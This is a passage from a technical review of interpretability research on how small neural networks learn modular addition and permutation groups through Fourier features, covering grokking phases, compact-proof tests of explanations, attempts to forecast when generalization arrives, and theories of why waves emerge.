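A full circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. In the sum, x, y and z appear only through u = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Writing v(j) for the position of corner j, the total for the standard irrep works out to

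score(z) = constant − c · Σ ReLU(v(u(j)) − v(j))

with c positive and a sum over the corners j. For the right answer, every corner stays in place and the penalty is zero. Any other u moves at least one corner to a higher position, provided all the positions differ, so the wrong candidate loses. With three objects at positions 1, 0 and −1, and c = 1, the penalties compare with the traces as follows:

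| u | e | s₁₂ | s₂₃ | s₁₃ | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from permuted vectors | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Score from matrix trace | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two rows have a correlation of 0.89, although the first can be computed without multiplying matrices. For five objects at the positions above, the correlation is 0.73. A fit between logits and traces is therefore weak evidence that a network multiplies matrices.

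The ρ-set account also makes sense of a puzzle in the earlier work. Across 50 training runs, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the standard irrep far more often than another irrep of the same dimension, its product with the sign. They never found the six-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues point out that the order follows the size of the smallest ρ-set:

| Irrep | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a full circuit |
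|---|---|---|
| Standard (4 dimensions) | 5 | 25 |
| First 5-dimensional | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign (4 dimensions) | 10 | 100 |
| Second 5-dimensional | 12 | 144 |
| 6-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

The networks have only 128 neurons, so those that learned the second five-dimensional irrep can't have contained the full circuit. They must use an incomplete version of it or something else.

### Why the spectrum did not settle the dispute

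All three accounts predict strong Fourier components at a few irreps. Matrix multiplication predicts them because the embeddings store an irrep's matrix entries. Coset detection predicts them, at least for the subgroup that fixes one object, because a list that is constant on that subgroup's cosets contains only the trivial and standard irreps. The argument is the same as in the three-object example.

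Neurons that detected cosets of other subgroups could have distinguished the accounts. For instance, lists that mark the 12 even permutations of four objects have 44.4% of their non-constant strength at the standard irrep, 44.4% at its product with the sign, and 11.2% at the sign. A neuron that detected this subgroup's cosets could have a spectrum spread over several irreps, but trained neurons concentrate on one. Stander and colleagues report this and say they cannot explain it. The matrix multiplication account doesn't explain why a neuron's inputs would be constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues proved that a list that uses a single irrep and is constant on cosets must come from a ρ-set.

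The Fourier transform returns a matrix for each irrep, but a spectrum keeps only the matrix's size and so omits part of the answer. Wu and colleagues examined the matrices themselves. They found that each had rank one, so two vectors describe it, and that a neuron's output matrix was close to a multiple of the product of its two input matrices. They guessed this second relation from the doubled phases in modular addition, which an amplitude spectrum also omits.

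The causal tests were not decisive either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions, this time on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except itself and {0}, so the coset account cannot apply in its exact form.

| Intervention | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
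| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects go in the same direction in both columns, so these interventions don't single out exact cosets. The results may still fit a looser account, since McCracken and colleagues describe neurons in networks with prime moduli as active on approximate cosets.

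### The test by compact proof

Wu and colleagues then converted the explanations into compact proofs of the networks' accuracy. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and computes the margin by which the correct answer's logit exceeds every other. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can deviate from the ideal ones. The real network is certain to answer correctly on every input pair whose margin exceeds this bound. Under the ρ-set account, the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs, so the program only needs to compute it for one.

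Of 100 networks trained on S₅, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45. It took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for testing every pair, but this timing leaves out the search for each neuron's irrep and vectors. That search was fragile, and Wu and colleagues ran it several times per network and kept the result with the best bound. The guarantees still hold, because the program checks whatever irreps and vectors it receives.

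A proof based on cosets guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. The coset account doesn't specify which values a neuron should assign to its cosets or how the output weights should vary, and the worst case for these unknowns exceeds the margin. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh, so the failure shows that the account is incomplete but not that it is false. They also obtained no useful bound from the matrix account, which provides no faster way to compute the ReLU step.

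### The networks without a guarantee

The guarantees fell into two groups, near 100% and at 0%, although all the networks were almost perfectly accurate. Of the 100 networks, 45 did not fit the ρ-set account. In some of these, the direction a varied between neurons, so the scores no longer depended on u alone. These networks had larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests training had reached a worse solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum the way ReLU neurons approximate an integral in modular addition, but have not tested this.

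The account covers even fewer networks for some other groups. It failed for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. Yet all 100 networks examined for S₅ had neurons that concentrate on one irrep and on cosets, so an analyst who relied on either property alone would have counted them all as explained.

In June 2026, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The surviving Fourier matrices have rank one, and the output matrix is proportional to the product of the two input matrices, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof assumes squared activations instead of ReLU, training on the complete table, and logits small enough to simplify the loss. It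 makes the concentration that puzzled Stander and colleagues much less mysterious, but it doesn't establish that neurons share a direction a or that their vectors form a ρ-set, the properties that fail in the unexplained networks. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists as open the related question of which irreps training selects from one random start to the next.

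## Following frequencies through training

All the analyses so far examine a finished network. Nanda and colleagues also examined earlier states of their modulus-113 transformer, which fitted its training pairs thousands of epochs before it produced correct outputs for any others. They asked whether the waves appear with the jump in test accuracy or grow unnoticed before it.

### Restricted and excluded loss

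Nanda and colleagues turned their frequency ablations into two measurements that an analyst can repeat on any saved copy of the network. Both begin with the two-dimensional DFT of the logits over all pairs (a, b).

The restricted loss is the network's loss when the analyst keeps only the constant term and the 20 terms at the five key frequencies. It measures how well the network would do using only its waves at those frequencies. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the analyst removes the key frequencies and keeps the rest. It is computed on training pairs because a network that has only memorized can't answer unseen ones, even with the key frequencies in place.

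A memorized table spreads over the whole spectrum, so it should survive the loss of five frequencies almost intact, while a solution built from waves should not. In the ideal case, the two losses come out as follows:

| What the network contains | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers only | High | Low |
| Waves only | Low | High |
| Both | Low | Low |

Both losses are needed because the network may still have the memorized answers when its restricted loss is low, and it may or may not have formed any waves when its excluded loss is low.

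### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

With these measurements, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases.

| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |

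During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises. The network still answers its training pairs correctly but depends more and more on waves to do so. Test accuracy jumps only in the third phase, after the network has begun to lose its memorized answers.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the last two phases to weight decay. The network needs smaller weights to solve the task with waves than with a memorized table, so the penalty favours the waves and then shrinks the weights that store the table. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply in cleanup. Networks trained without weight decay or some other regularization never generalized.

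The waves are still forming during the jump, however, since the restricted loss keeps falling while test loss drops. The length of the plateau before the jump also varies. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer of the same design many times with modulus 97. Every run fitted its training pairs within 250 steps, but in the runs that generalized, test accuracy reached 95% anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

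On another task, the restricted loss is of little use for predicting the jump early. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) adapted it to networks that decide whether two numbers are both even or both odd. After a plateau of thousands of epochs, it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. Something had changed earlier, because brief increases in weight decay began to make generalization happen sooner, in a regular way, while test accuracy was still at chance. But finding this required training 3,310 altered copies of a single run to the end.

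### Square waves in networks that have only memorized

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026), Swaroop looked for the algorithm in the weights themselves. Swaroop trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons and no attention on arithmetic modulo 97. Some networks trained on only correct labels, and others trained with 5% to 30% of the labels replaced by wrong ones.

In most neurons of the networks with correct labels, the input weights were close to square waves, which switch between one positive and one negative value. Suppose a neuron's two square waves, one for a and one for b, take the values 1 and −1. Their sum is 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU lets only the 2 through, so the neuron is active only when both inputs lie in the positive half of their cycle. If the output weights follow a cosine whose phase is the sum of the two input phases, a neuron of frequency k with random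 input phases adds on average

(2/π²) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

to the logit for c. This is the clock formula again, up to a constant factor. Cosine input weights give the same result with a smaller factor, 4/(3π²).

Swaroop then built an idealized copy of each network, using the DFT to find one frequency for each neuron and a phase for each of its three lists of weights. In the copy, perfect square waves replaced the input weights and a perfect cosine replaced the output weights. All the waves had amplitude 1, and the copy had no biases. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs.

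| Network | Original | Idealized copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, correct labels | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| Fully trained, 30% wrong labels | 0.40% | 95.8% |
| Training pairs just memorized, correct labels | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| Training pairs just memorized, 30% wrong labels | 0.10% | 67.6% |

In the second row, the original does worse than guessing, which would score about 1%. But some of the 95.8% comes from the template that Swaroop imposed, and three further results help to separate the template's contribution from the rest.

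The procedure gives only chance accuracy when applied to random weights, so the template cannot perform addition by itself. A network built from scratch, with random input phases and each output phase set to their sum, reaches 98.5%. The particular phases and frequencies in a trained network therefore hardly matter, as long as they are well spread. The trained network must supply the relation between the phases in each neuron. The template supplies the clean waveform and the equal amplitudes, which matter a lot early in training. When Swaroop kept the learned amplitudes and biases, the copies of networks that had just memorized their pairs scored only 37% to 63%.

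The procedure can also miss an algorithm. Networks with tanh neurons answered 99.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but their idealized copies scored 0.8%. In those neurons, the output phase either equals the sum of the input phases or differs from it by half a turn, and the template does not allow for the half-turn difference.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present, which seems right for the phase relation. This need not conflict with the finding of Nanda and colleagues that the key frequencies go unused during memorization, because the two studies measured different things in different kinds of network. The excluded loss used by Nanda and colleagues tests whether the network's answers depend on those frequencies. Swaroop's idealized copy tests only whether the weights contain enough information to build a working network.

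### Interventions on training

If training is slow because sparse waves take a long time to emerge, encouraging sparsity should speed it up. *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, 2026) added a penalty on the absolute size of the Fourier coefficients in the embedding and output layers, which pushes weak coefficients to zero and leaves a few strong ones. The networks trained up to three times faster, without the grokking delay.

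The penalty does not specify which frequencies the network uses, but the analyst must know that a Fourier basis suits the task. Mehendale and Chopra tried a more general way to encourage compactness, limiting how many independent directions a weight matrix could use, but it did not help. Compared with a control built the same way but without the limit, limiting the neurons' input weights never made the network generalize earlier, and limiting the embedding prevented generalization in 15 of 20 runs.

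Dalal and colleagues also found that networks that learn addition and subtraction use the same frequencies for both. When networks learn addition and multiplication, they mix the two spectra in the same embedding dimensions, which makes it harder to intervene on one operation alone. Applying the penalty to groups of dimensions separated the spectra.

The training procedure can also change how a network arranges its solution. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, which computes and scales the updates to each weight. They used ReLU networks with two hidden layers and modulus 31. With a standard rule, some neurons get much larger gradients than others, and weight decay shrinks the neurons with small gradients. The altered rule rescaled the first layer's gradients to be the same size for every neuron.

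They measured how widely the computation was spread with an effective number of neurons, (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. It was about 154 of 256 under the standard rule, with 99.8% test accuracy, and 254 under the altered rule, with 97.6%. Under the standard rule, the computation involved nearly all neurons when the network first fitted its training pairs, then narrowed to fewer during the delay before generalization. Some other rules did not lead to generalization. Feedback alignment, which sends error signals back through fixed random weights, produced networks that memorized their training pairs but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs.

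Sager and colleagues tested whether the two solutions depend on the same kind of waves by removing frequencies from the input weights, comparing the effect of removing the strongest ones with that of removing random ones. Modulus 31 has 15 frequencies.

| Test accuracy after | Standard rule | Equalized gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the 4 strongest frequencies | 57% | 42% |
| Keeping 4 random frequencies | 21% | 23% |
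| Removing the 4 strongest frequencies | 44% | 73% |
| Removing 4 random frequencies | 83% | 87% |

Both networks depend more on their strongest frequencies than on random ones, but the difference is smaller with equalized gradients, where the network uses more frequencies. Sager and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is the same and only the number of neurons differs. The fits support this less firmly than the wording suggests. Waves of a + b − c explained 57% of the variance in the logits under the standard rule and 42% with equalized gradients. The fitted waves alone classify every unseen pair correctly, so the unexplained part isn't needed for the answer, but nobody has identified what it is.

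### Predicting the transition

Nanda and colleagues presented their measures as a possible step towards predicting sudden new abilities in larger AI models. If a circuit grows for thousands of steps before it affects behaviour, developers who tracked it would have time to react. But calculating the restricted and excluded loss requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, researchers usually work in this order, dissecting the final mechanism, then deriving a measure from it and applying that measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the transition would come.

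One way around the problem is to guess the frequencies early. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between a frequency's strength in the random initial embedding and its chance of surviving training. When they enlarged one frequency well beyond the others before training, it survived almost every time. A classifier that used each frequency's strength and growth at step 4 separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. However, only three to five frequencies survive, out of 29 when p is 59, so unless the sample was balanced, a classifier that always predicted a frequency would die out would do about as well. Knowing the frequencies would also not be enough to predict when the jump happens.

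Another option is a Fourier measure that can be computed without knowing the key frequencies. One such measure, the Gini coefficient of the weights' spectrum, rose sharply only during cleanup in the modulus-113 transformer, too late to warn of generalization. Mehendale and Chopra tested another, the inverse participation ratio of the neurons' spectra. It rose before generalization, but it also rose in every network that never generalized, so it would have given a false alarm in each of them.

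Several attempts drop the Fourier transform of the weights altogether:

- Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, took the Fourier transform of the training loss over the first 400 steps. Strong early oscillations tended to occur at the settings where networks later generalized. This concerns whether a network will generalize, not when.
- Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's last hidden vectors vary across directions. This entropy fell below a threshold about 1,020 steps before generalization in ten runs, and had a correlation of −0.82 with a measure of Fourier structure. Forecasts based on it had a margin of about 6,000 steps either way. In networks without attention, the entropy also collapsed when no generalization followed.
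- Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, compared the weights after updates on two batches of data with the weights after the same updates in reverse order. On modular arithmetic, the difference grew sharply 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. It also gave advance notice on two language-like tasks, in which networks translated commands into actions or tracked nested brackets.
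- *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that the delay grows exponentially with the overall size of the weights, relative to a critical value for each task.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that work of this kind rarely tests its signals as forecasts by reporting their lead time and false alarm rate. In Howe's 466 grokking runs, a forecast based on weight size gave no advance warning when an intervention held that size fixed. On the algorithmic tasks, no method kept the false alarm rate below 5%, because networks that could never generalize showed stronger signs of progress than those that were about to.

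Howe had more success forecasting when small language models learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the first time. Induction depends on an attention head that looks at the previous token, and this head forms first. Across 30 training runs, the head appeared a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when induction appeared, but it gave only 50 steps' notice. With the forecast's settings fixed beforehand, its interval contained the step at which induction appeared in 19 of 20 new runs.

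Howe then designed an artificial language in which attention to the previous token is useful for something other than induction. In that language, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not form. The false alarms disappeared when he also required an early sign of copying behaviour. The forecast still depended on knowing the precursor circuit beforehand, and most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Howe also measured false alarms using 33 runs in which he had made induction impossible, while the developer of a frontier model typically has a single training run and nothing to compare it with.

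## Why training on modular addition produces waves

A network can add modulo p without using waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. The network has two neurons for each input pair. They raise the logit of the correct answer by 1 for that pair, and their outputs cancel for every other pair. Each list of weights has a single nonzero entry, so its spectrum is flat. With p = 71, the network has 10,082 neurons and adds every pair correctly.

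The reason trained networks so often contain waves therefore has to come from training, not from the task alone. Most of the mathematical work on how training does this simplifies the network in the same way, by assuming that neurons square their input.

### An explicit solution

In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) wrote down weights that solve the task with one layer of squaring neurons and no attention. Consider first a simplified version in which a and b share the same input weights. Choose a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p, and give a neuron the input weights cos(wa + f) and cos(wb + f), where f is its phase. Squaring their sum gives

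(cos(wa + f) + cos(wb + f))² = 1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2f) + cos(w(a − b)) + ½·cos(2wa + 2f) + ½·cos(2wb + 2f)

Only the second term is a wave of a + b. Now let the neuron's output weight for candidate c be cos(wc + 2f), with twice the input phase. Multiplying the useful term by this weight gives

½·cos(w(a + b − c)) + ½·cos(w(a + b + c) + 4f)

The first part no longer contains f, so it is the same for every neuron at this frequency and adds up across them. The second part changes with f and cancels if the phases are evenly spread. Three neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough for this cancellation. The constant term and the wave of a − b cancel in the same way.

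The waves of 2a and 2b do not cancel completely. Each leaves a part without f, and the average over neurons is

½·cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2b − c)) = cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the pizza formula with a square in place of the absolute value, and it has the same weakness when two inputs lie opposite each other on the circle.

Gromov's solution avoids the problem by giving a and b separate input weights with independent phases f and g, and setting the output phase to f + g. The leftover waves of 2a and 2b then depend on f − g, so they cancel too. This leaves ½·cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock formula. The table adds up all three frequencies for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, where the right answer is 2.

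| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared phase | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Separate phases | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

With a shared phase, the candidates 2a = 6 and 2b = 12, which is 5 modulo 7, also score above the rest. He and colleagues proved that this happens for every odd prime p. When a and b differ, these false peaks rise half as far as the true one, so the network still answers correctly. With large enough weights, the softmax assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer.

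Gromov then trained such networks on about half of the pairs, using plain gradient descent and mean squared error, which compares every logit with a target of 1 or 0. The networks grokked and found nearly the same solution, with output phases close to the sum of the two input phases. They reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs when its phases are random, probably because training can adjust the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better.

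None of this required weight decay. Nanda and colleagues had found that their transformers never generalized without some form of regularization, so whether regularization is needed depends on the network and the loss.

### The largest margin

Gromov's formula shows that waves are one solution, and Morwani and colleagues asked when waves are the best solution, as measured by the margin. For one input pair, the margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit. For a network, it is the smallest margin over all p² pairs. Scaling up all the weights would increase the margin, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size.

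Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of all squared weights. Morwani and colleagues use an unusual measure of total size, the L₂,₃ norm. They take the length of each neuron's full list of weights, cube it, add up the cubes and take the cube root. The output of a squaring neuron grows with the cube of its weights, so this norm is the same whether one neuron does a job or several share it. They use this property in their proof to assemble good neurons into a good network.

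For networks with at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons and the complete table as data, they proved that every solution with the largest possible margin has these properties:

- Each active neuron has a single frequency, the same for both inputs and the output.
- Its output phase is the sum of its two input phases.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The first property follows from how a neuron raises the right logit above the average wrong one. Let U, V and W be the neuron's amplitudes at one frequency in its weights for a, b and c. The neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to the sum, over all frequencies, of

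U · V · W · cos(phase of U + phase of V − phase of W)

The cosine is largest when the phases match, which gives the second property. The norm limits the sum of U², V² and W² over all frequencies, but the contribution is a product of three amplitudes. Splitting that sum equally between two frequencies gives 2 · (½)^(3/2), or about 71%, of what one frequency would give, so a neuron contributes most when it has only one frequency.

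The third property comes from the network as a whole. When the margin is as large as possible, all wrong answers to a question have the same score, so the logits form a single spike at c = a + b. A spike contains every frequency, as in the worked example with one nonzero entry, and each neuron can supply only one, so the network needs neurons at every frequency. Eight neurons per frequency are enough to build such a network exactly. They work in pairs because two squaring neurons can multiply two waves, using the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy.

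Wei and colleagues proved that when the penalty on the weights is very small, the network with the lowest possible penalized training loss has nearly the largest margin. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds that network. But in an experiment with p = 71 and 500 neurons, the squaring network approached the predicted margin, and each neuron had almost all its power at one frequency. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, neurons typically had somewhat less of their power at one frequency, around 90%.

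Morwani and colleagues also extended the theorem to other groups with real irreps. For the group of permutations of five objects, the theorem predicts that every irrep except the trivial one appears, provided the network has at least 1,190 neurons. The ReLU networks in the dispute over this group had 128, which is one possible reason some irreps never appeared in them.

### Frequencies that compete within a neuron

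The margin argument compares only finished networks. He et al. instead tracked how the weights change during training from a random start. They studied the network with shared input weights, where the output phase settles at twice the input phase.

To test whether squaring is a reasonable substitute for ReLU, researchers trained a network with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, x², x⁴ or the exponential function, but fell to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, no better than guessing. ReLU(x) is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. When phases are evenly spread, the x/2 parts cancel across neurons, leaving |x|/2, which is symmetric around 0, as x² is.

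The phases in the trained network were indeed close to uniform within each frequency, and the neurons had similar amplitudes. To see what this evenness contributes, He and colleagues built networks by hand with 128 neurons and varied the number of frequencies:

| Frequencies used | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.029 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

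Restricting the phases raised the loss even more. With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of a network that gives all 23 answers equal probability.

A randomly initialized neuron contains every frequency at once. Let α be the amplitude of one frequency in its input weights, β the amplitude in its output weights, and D the misalignment, meaning twice the input phase minus the output phase. While all the weights are small, these three quantities approximately follow

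dα/dt = 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt = p · α² · cos D

dD/dt = −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

These equations involve no other neurons or frequencies, so each frequency in each neuron develops independently. When D is small, its cosine is close to 1 and both amplitudes grow. When D is more than a quarter turn, both amplitudes shrink until the phases have turned enough to bring D down to a quarter turn. The amplitudes also grow faster as they get larger.

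This acceleration lets a small initial advantage determine which frequency dominates a neuron. If the phases are aligned and α = √2·β, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ², and β becomes infinite after a finite time that is inversely proportional to its starting value. When β becomes infinite for one frequency, a rival that started 10% smaller has grown only tenfold. The equations stop holding for real weights well before that, but by then one frequency already dominates the neuron.

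He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random start determines the outcome. They prove that if all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. For unequal amplitudes, they rely on simulations, in which larger and better aligned frequencies did better. This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that a frequency's initial strength correlates with its survival, although Ding and colleagues measured whole embeddings, not single neurons.

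The equations also connect the two theories, because while the weights are small, reducing the usual classification loss is approximately the same as increasing the average margin, which Morwani and colleagues maximized for each neuron.

### Grokking in three stages

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. They attribute the result to two forces, weight decay and the pressure to reduce the loss.

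In the first stage, training mainly reduces the loss. The network memorizes its training pairs and, because it treats a and b identically, also answers their mirror images (b, a) correctly. Test accuracy therefore reaches about 70% before the network can answer any pair it hasn't seen in either order. After about 1,000 steps, it had learned the pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set, but its accuracy on the other training pairs had dropped to zero, and it learned those later. By the end of this stage, one frequency was already the strongest in many neurons, with weaker ones mixed in.

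In the second stage, both forces matter. The weights keep growing, but weight decay removes the weaker frequencies, and the test loss falls sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so low that weight decay acts almost alone. The weights shrink, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

Nanda and colleagues also attributed the final cleanup to weight decay, but in their transformer the total size of the weights was already falling while the waves formed. The three-stage account is based on measurements of one small network. The proofs about competing frequencies assume that the network trains on the complete addition table, which leaves no unseen sums to generalize to.

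### Deriving the waves from the data

He and his colleagues chose the Fourier basis before writing their equations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) tries to derive the basis from the training data. Its probability signatures are tables of how often inputs and answers occur together.

For a fixed input a, the complete addition table pairs each b with one answer, c = a + b. Up to a factor of 1/p, the matrix of these pairs shifts a list by a places around the circle. Shifts can be applied in any order with the same result, so their matrices share a set of eigenvectors, which are lists that each matrix only multiplies by a number.

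For a shift by one place, every entry of an eigenvector must be the same multiple ω of the entry before it. After p steps the list returns to its start, so ω^p = 1, and the only eigenvectors are the complex waves of the DFT. For small weights, the leading part of the gradient depends on the data through these shift matrices, so it acts on each frequency separately. As in the earlier theory, one frequency comes to dominate each growing neuron, and its phases align. With weight decay, a neuron shrinks to zero unless one of its frequencies starts to grow rapidly soon enough.

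The derivation also gives a reason the activation function must be curved. Knowing only the input a doesn't help predict the answer, so the gradient terms from the activation's slope at 0 cancel, leaving only the term from its curvature. A linear activation has no curvature, and tanh has none at 0. In the experiments, networks with linear or tanh activations generalized poorly, while those with squaring or ReLU worked.

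Yet Swaroop's tanh networks generalized almost perfectly. Biases may explain the difference, because they shift a neuron's input away from 0 to where tanh is curved. The curvature has opposite signs on the two sides of 0, which would also explain the half-turn differences in phase that Swaroop observed.

With p = 113 and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the gradient predicted by the approximation had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or more with the real one. In a smaller test with p = 7, about half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. Guessing would be right a third of the time, because only three frequencies are available when p is 7.

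As a harder test, the researchers checked whether the method could predict a different basis by applying it to XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. Its signatures share the Hadamard basis, whose elements switch between two values according to the binary digits. Trained neurons concentrated on single elements of that basis, as predicted. An analyst can compute these signatures without knowing the algebra of the task, which would help in choosing a transform, at least when most of the table is available and a shared basis exists.

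### Grokking without a neural network

*Emergence in non-neural models* removes both neurons and gradient descent. Its Recursive Feature Machines use a kernel machine, which predicts from weighted similarities between a new input and the training examples. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit the kernel machine exactly to the training data.
2. Measure which directions in the input affect its predictions most, by averaging products of its gradients.
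3. Rescale the inputs to emphasize those directions, and repeat.

With p = 61, the training loss was zero in every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then jumped to 100%. Meanwhile, the matrix that rescales the inputs moved steadily towards a circulant form. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are Fourier waves for the same reason that those of the shift matrices are.

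The researchers then skipped feature learning and transformed the inputs with random circulant matrices instead. An ordinary kernel machine learned modular arithmetic easily from these inputs, and neural networks trained much faster on similarly transformed ones. The researchers also proved that kernel machines with circulant features carry out the Fourier multiplication algorithm. The evidence that features become circulant during training is mainly experimental.

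This result makes it unlikely that the waves are specific to neurons or gradient descent. The common element is the addition table, which looks the same after a shift around the circle. The result also weakens explanations of grokking that depend on weight decay, which this method doesn't use.

### From the theorems to trained transformers

Where the assumptions hold, an analyst can predict before training that each active neuron in a network of squaring neurons will settle on one frequency and that its phases will add up. A sparse spectrum then confirms the theory but reveals little about the particular network, while a dense spectrum would be surprising and worth investigating. The transformer that adds modulo 113 violates these assumptions in several ways.

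| | Theorems | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Squaring, or smooth near 0 | ReLU |
| Training pairs | Usually all | 30% |
| Penalty on weights | Cubic, ordinary or none | Ordinary weight decay |
| Structure | One layer of neurons | Attention, then neurons |
| Frequencies in the solution | All, at the largest margin | 5 of 56 |

The replacement experiment suggests that the difference in activation matters least for the choice of frequency, but it does change the shape of the waves. He and colleagues started ReLU neurons at a single frequency and found that weak frequencies at three and five times the original appeared in the input weights. A square wave contains the same odd multiples. In Swaroop's hand-built networks, square-wave input weights were more accurate than cosines with ReLU but less accurate with squaring. The theory for squaring neurons therefore predicts the right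 frequencies but too smooth a wave. Squaring also trains badly, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest.

Partial data is a larger gap, because a random sample of the table is not exactly symmetric under shifts. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* bounds the resulting error in the gradient, and the bound on the error's variance is about nine times larger with 30% of the pairs than with 80%. Experiments are more encouraging. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* reports that networks trained on half of the data for adding four numbers modulo 11 also learned periodic weights close to an explicit solution.

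The theorems explain attention and depth least well. None of the proofs covers attention weights that vary with the input, which supply some of the products in the modulus-113 transformer. The largest-margin solution also uses every frequency, whereas transformers and deeper networks use only a handful. Gromov suggested that depth could even change the basis, and that deep convolutional networks trained on hierarchical data might learn wavelets, which are waves confined to a short stretch, instead of Fourier waves.

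## Spectral bias and the order in which functions are learned

The theories of modular addition explain why neurons learn waves when the training data is a table of sums. Older research applies Fourier analysis to the function a network computes rather than to its weights. Researchers train a network on ordinary numerical inputs and track the spectrum of its output during training. They have found that networks usually fit the slowly varying parts of a target function first, a tendency known as spectral bias or the frequency principle.

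"Frequency" here describes how quickly the output changes as an input coordinate changes. For an image classifier, a high frequency means that a slight change in one pixel's brightness can change the answer. The term does not refer to fine detail within the image.

### Fitting a sum of sine waves

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The training data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Every 100 training steps, they took the Fourier transform of the network's output and found that the low frequencies reached their target amplitudes first.

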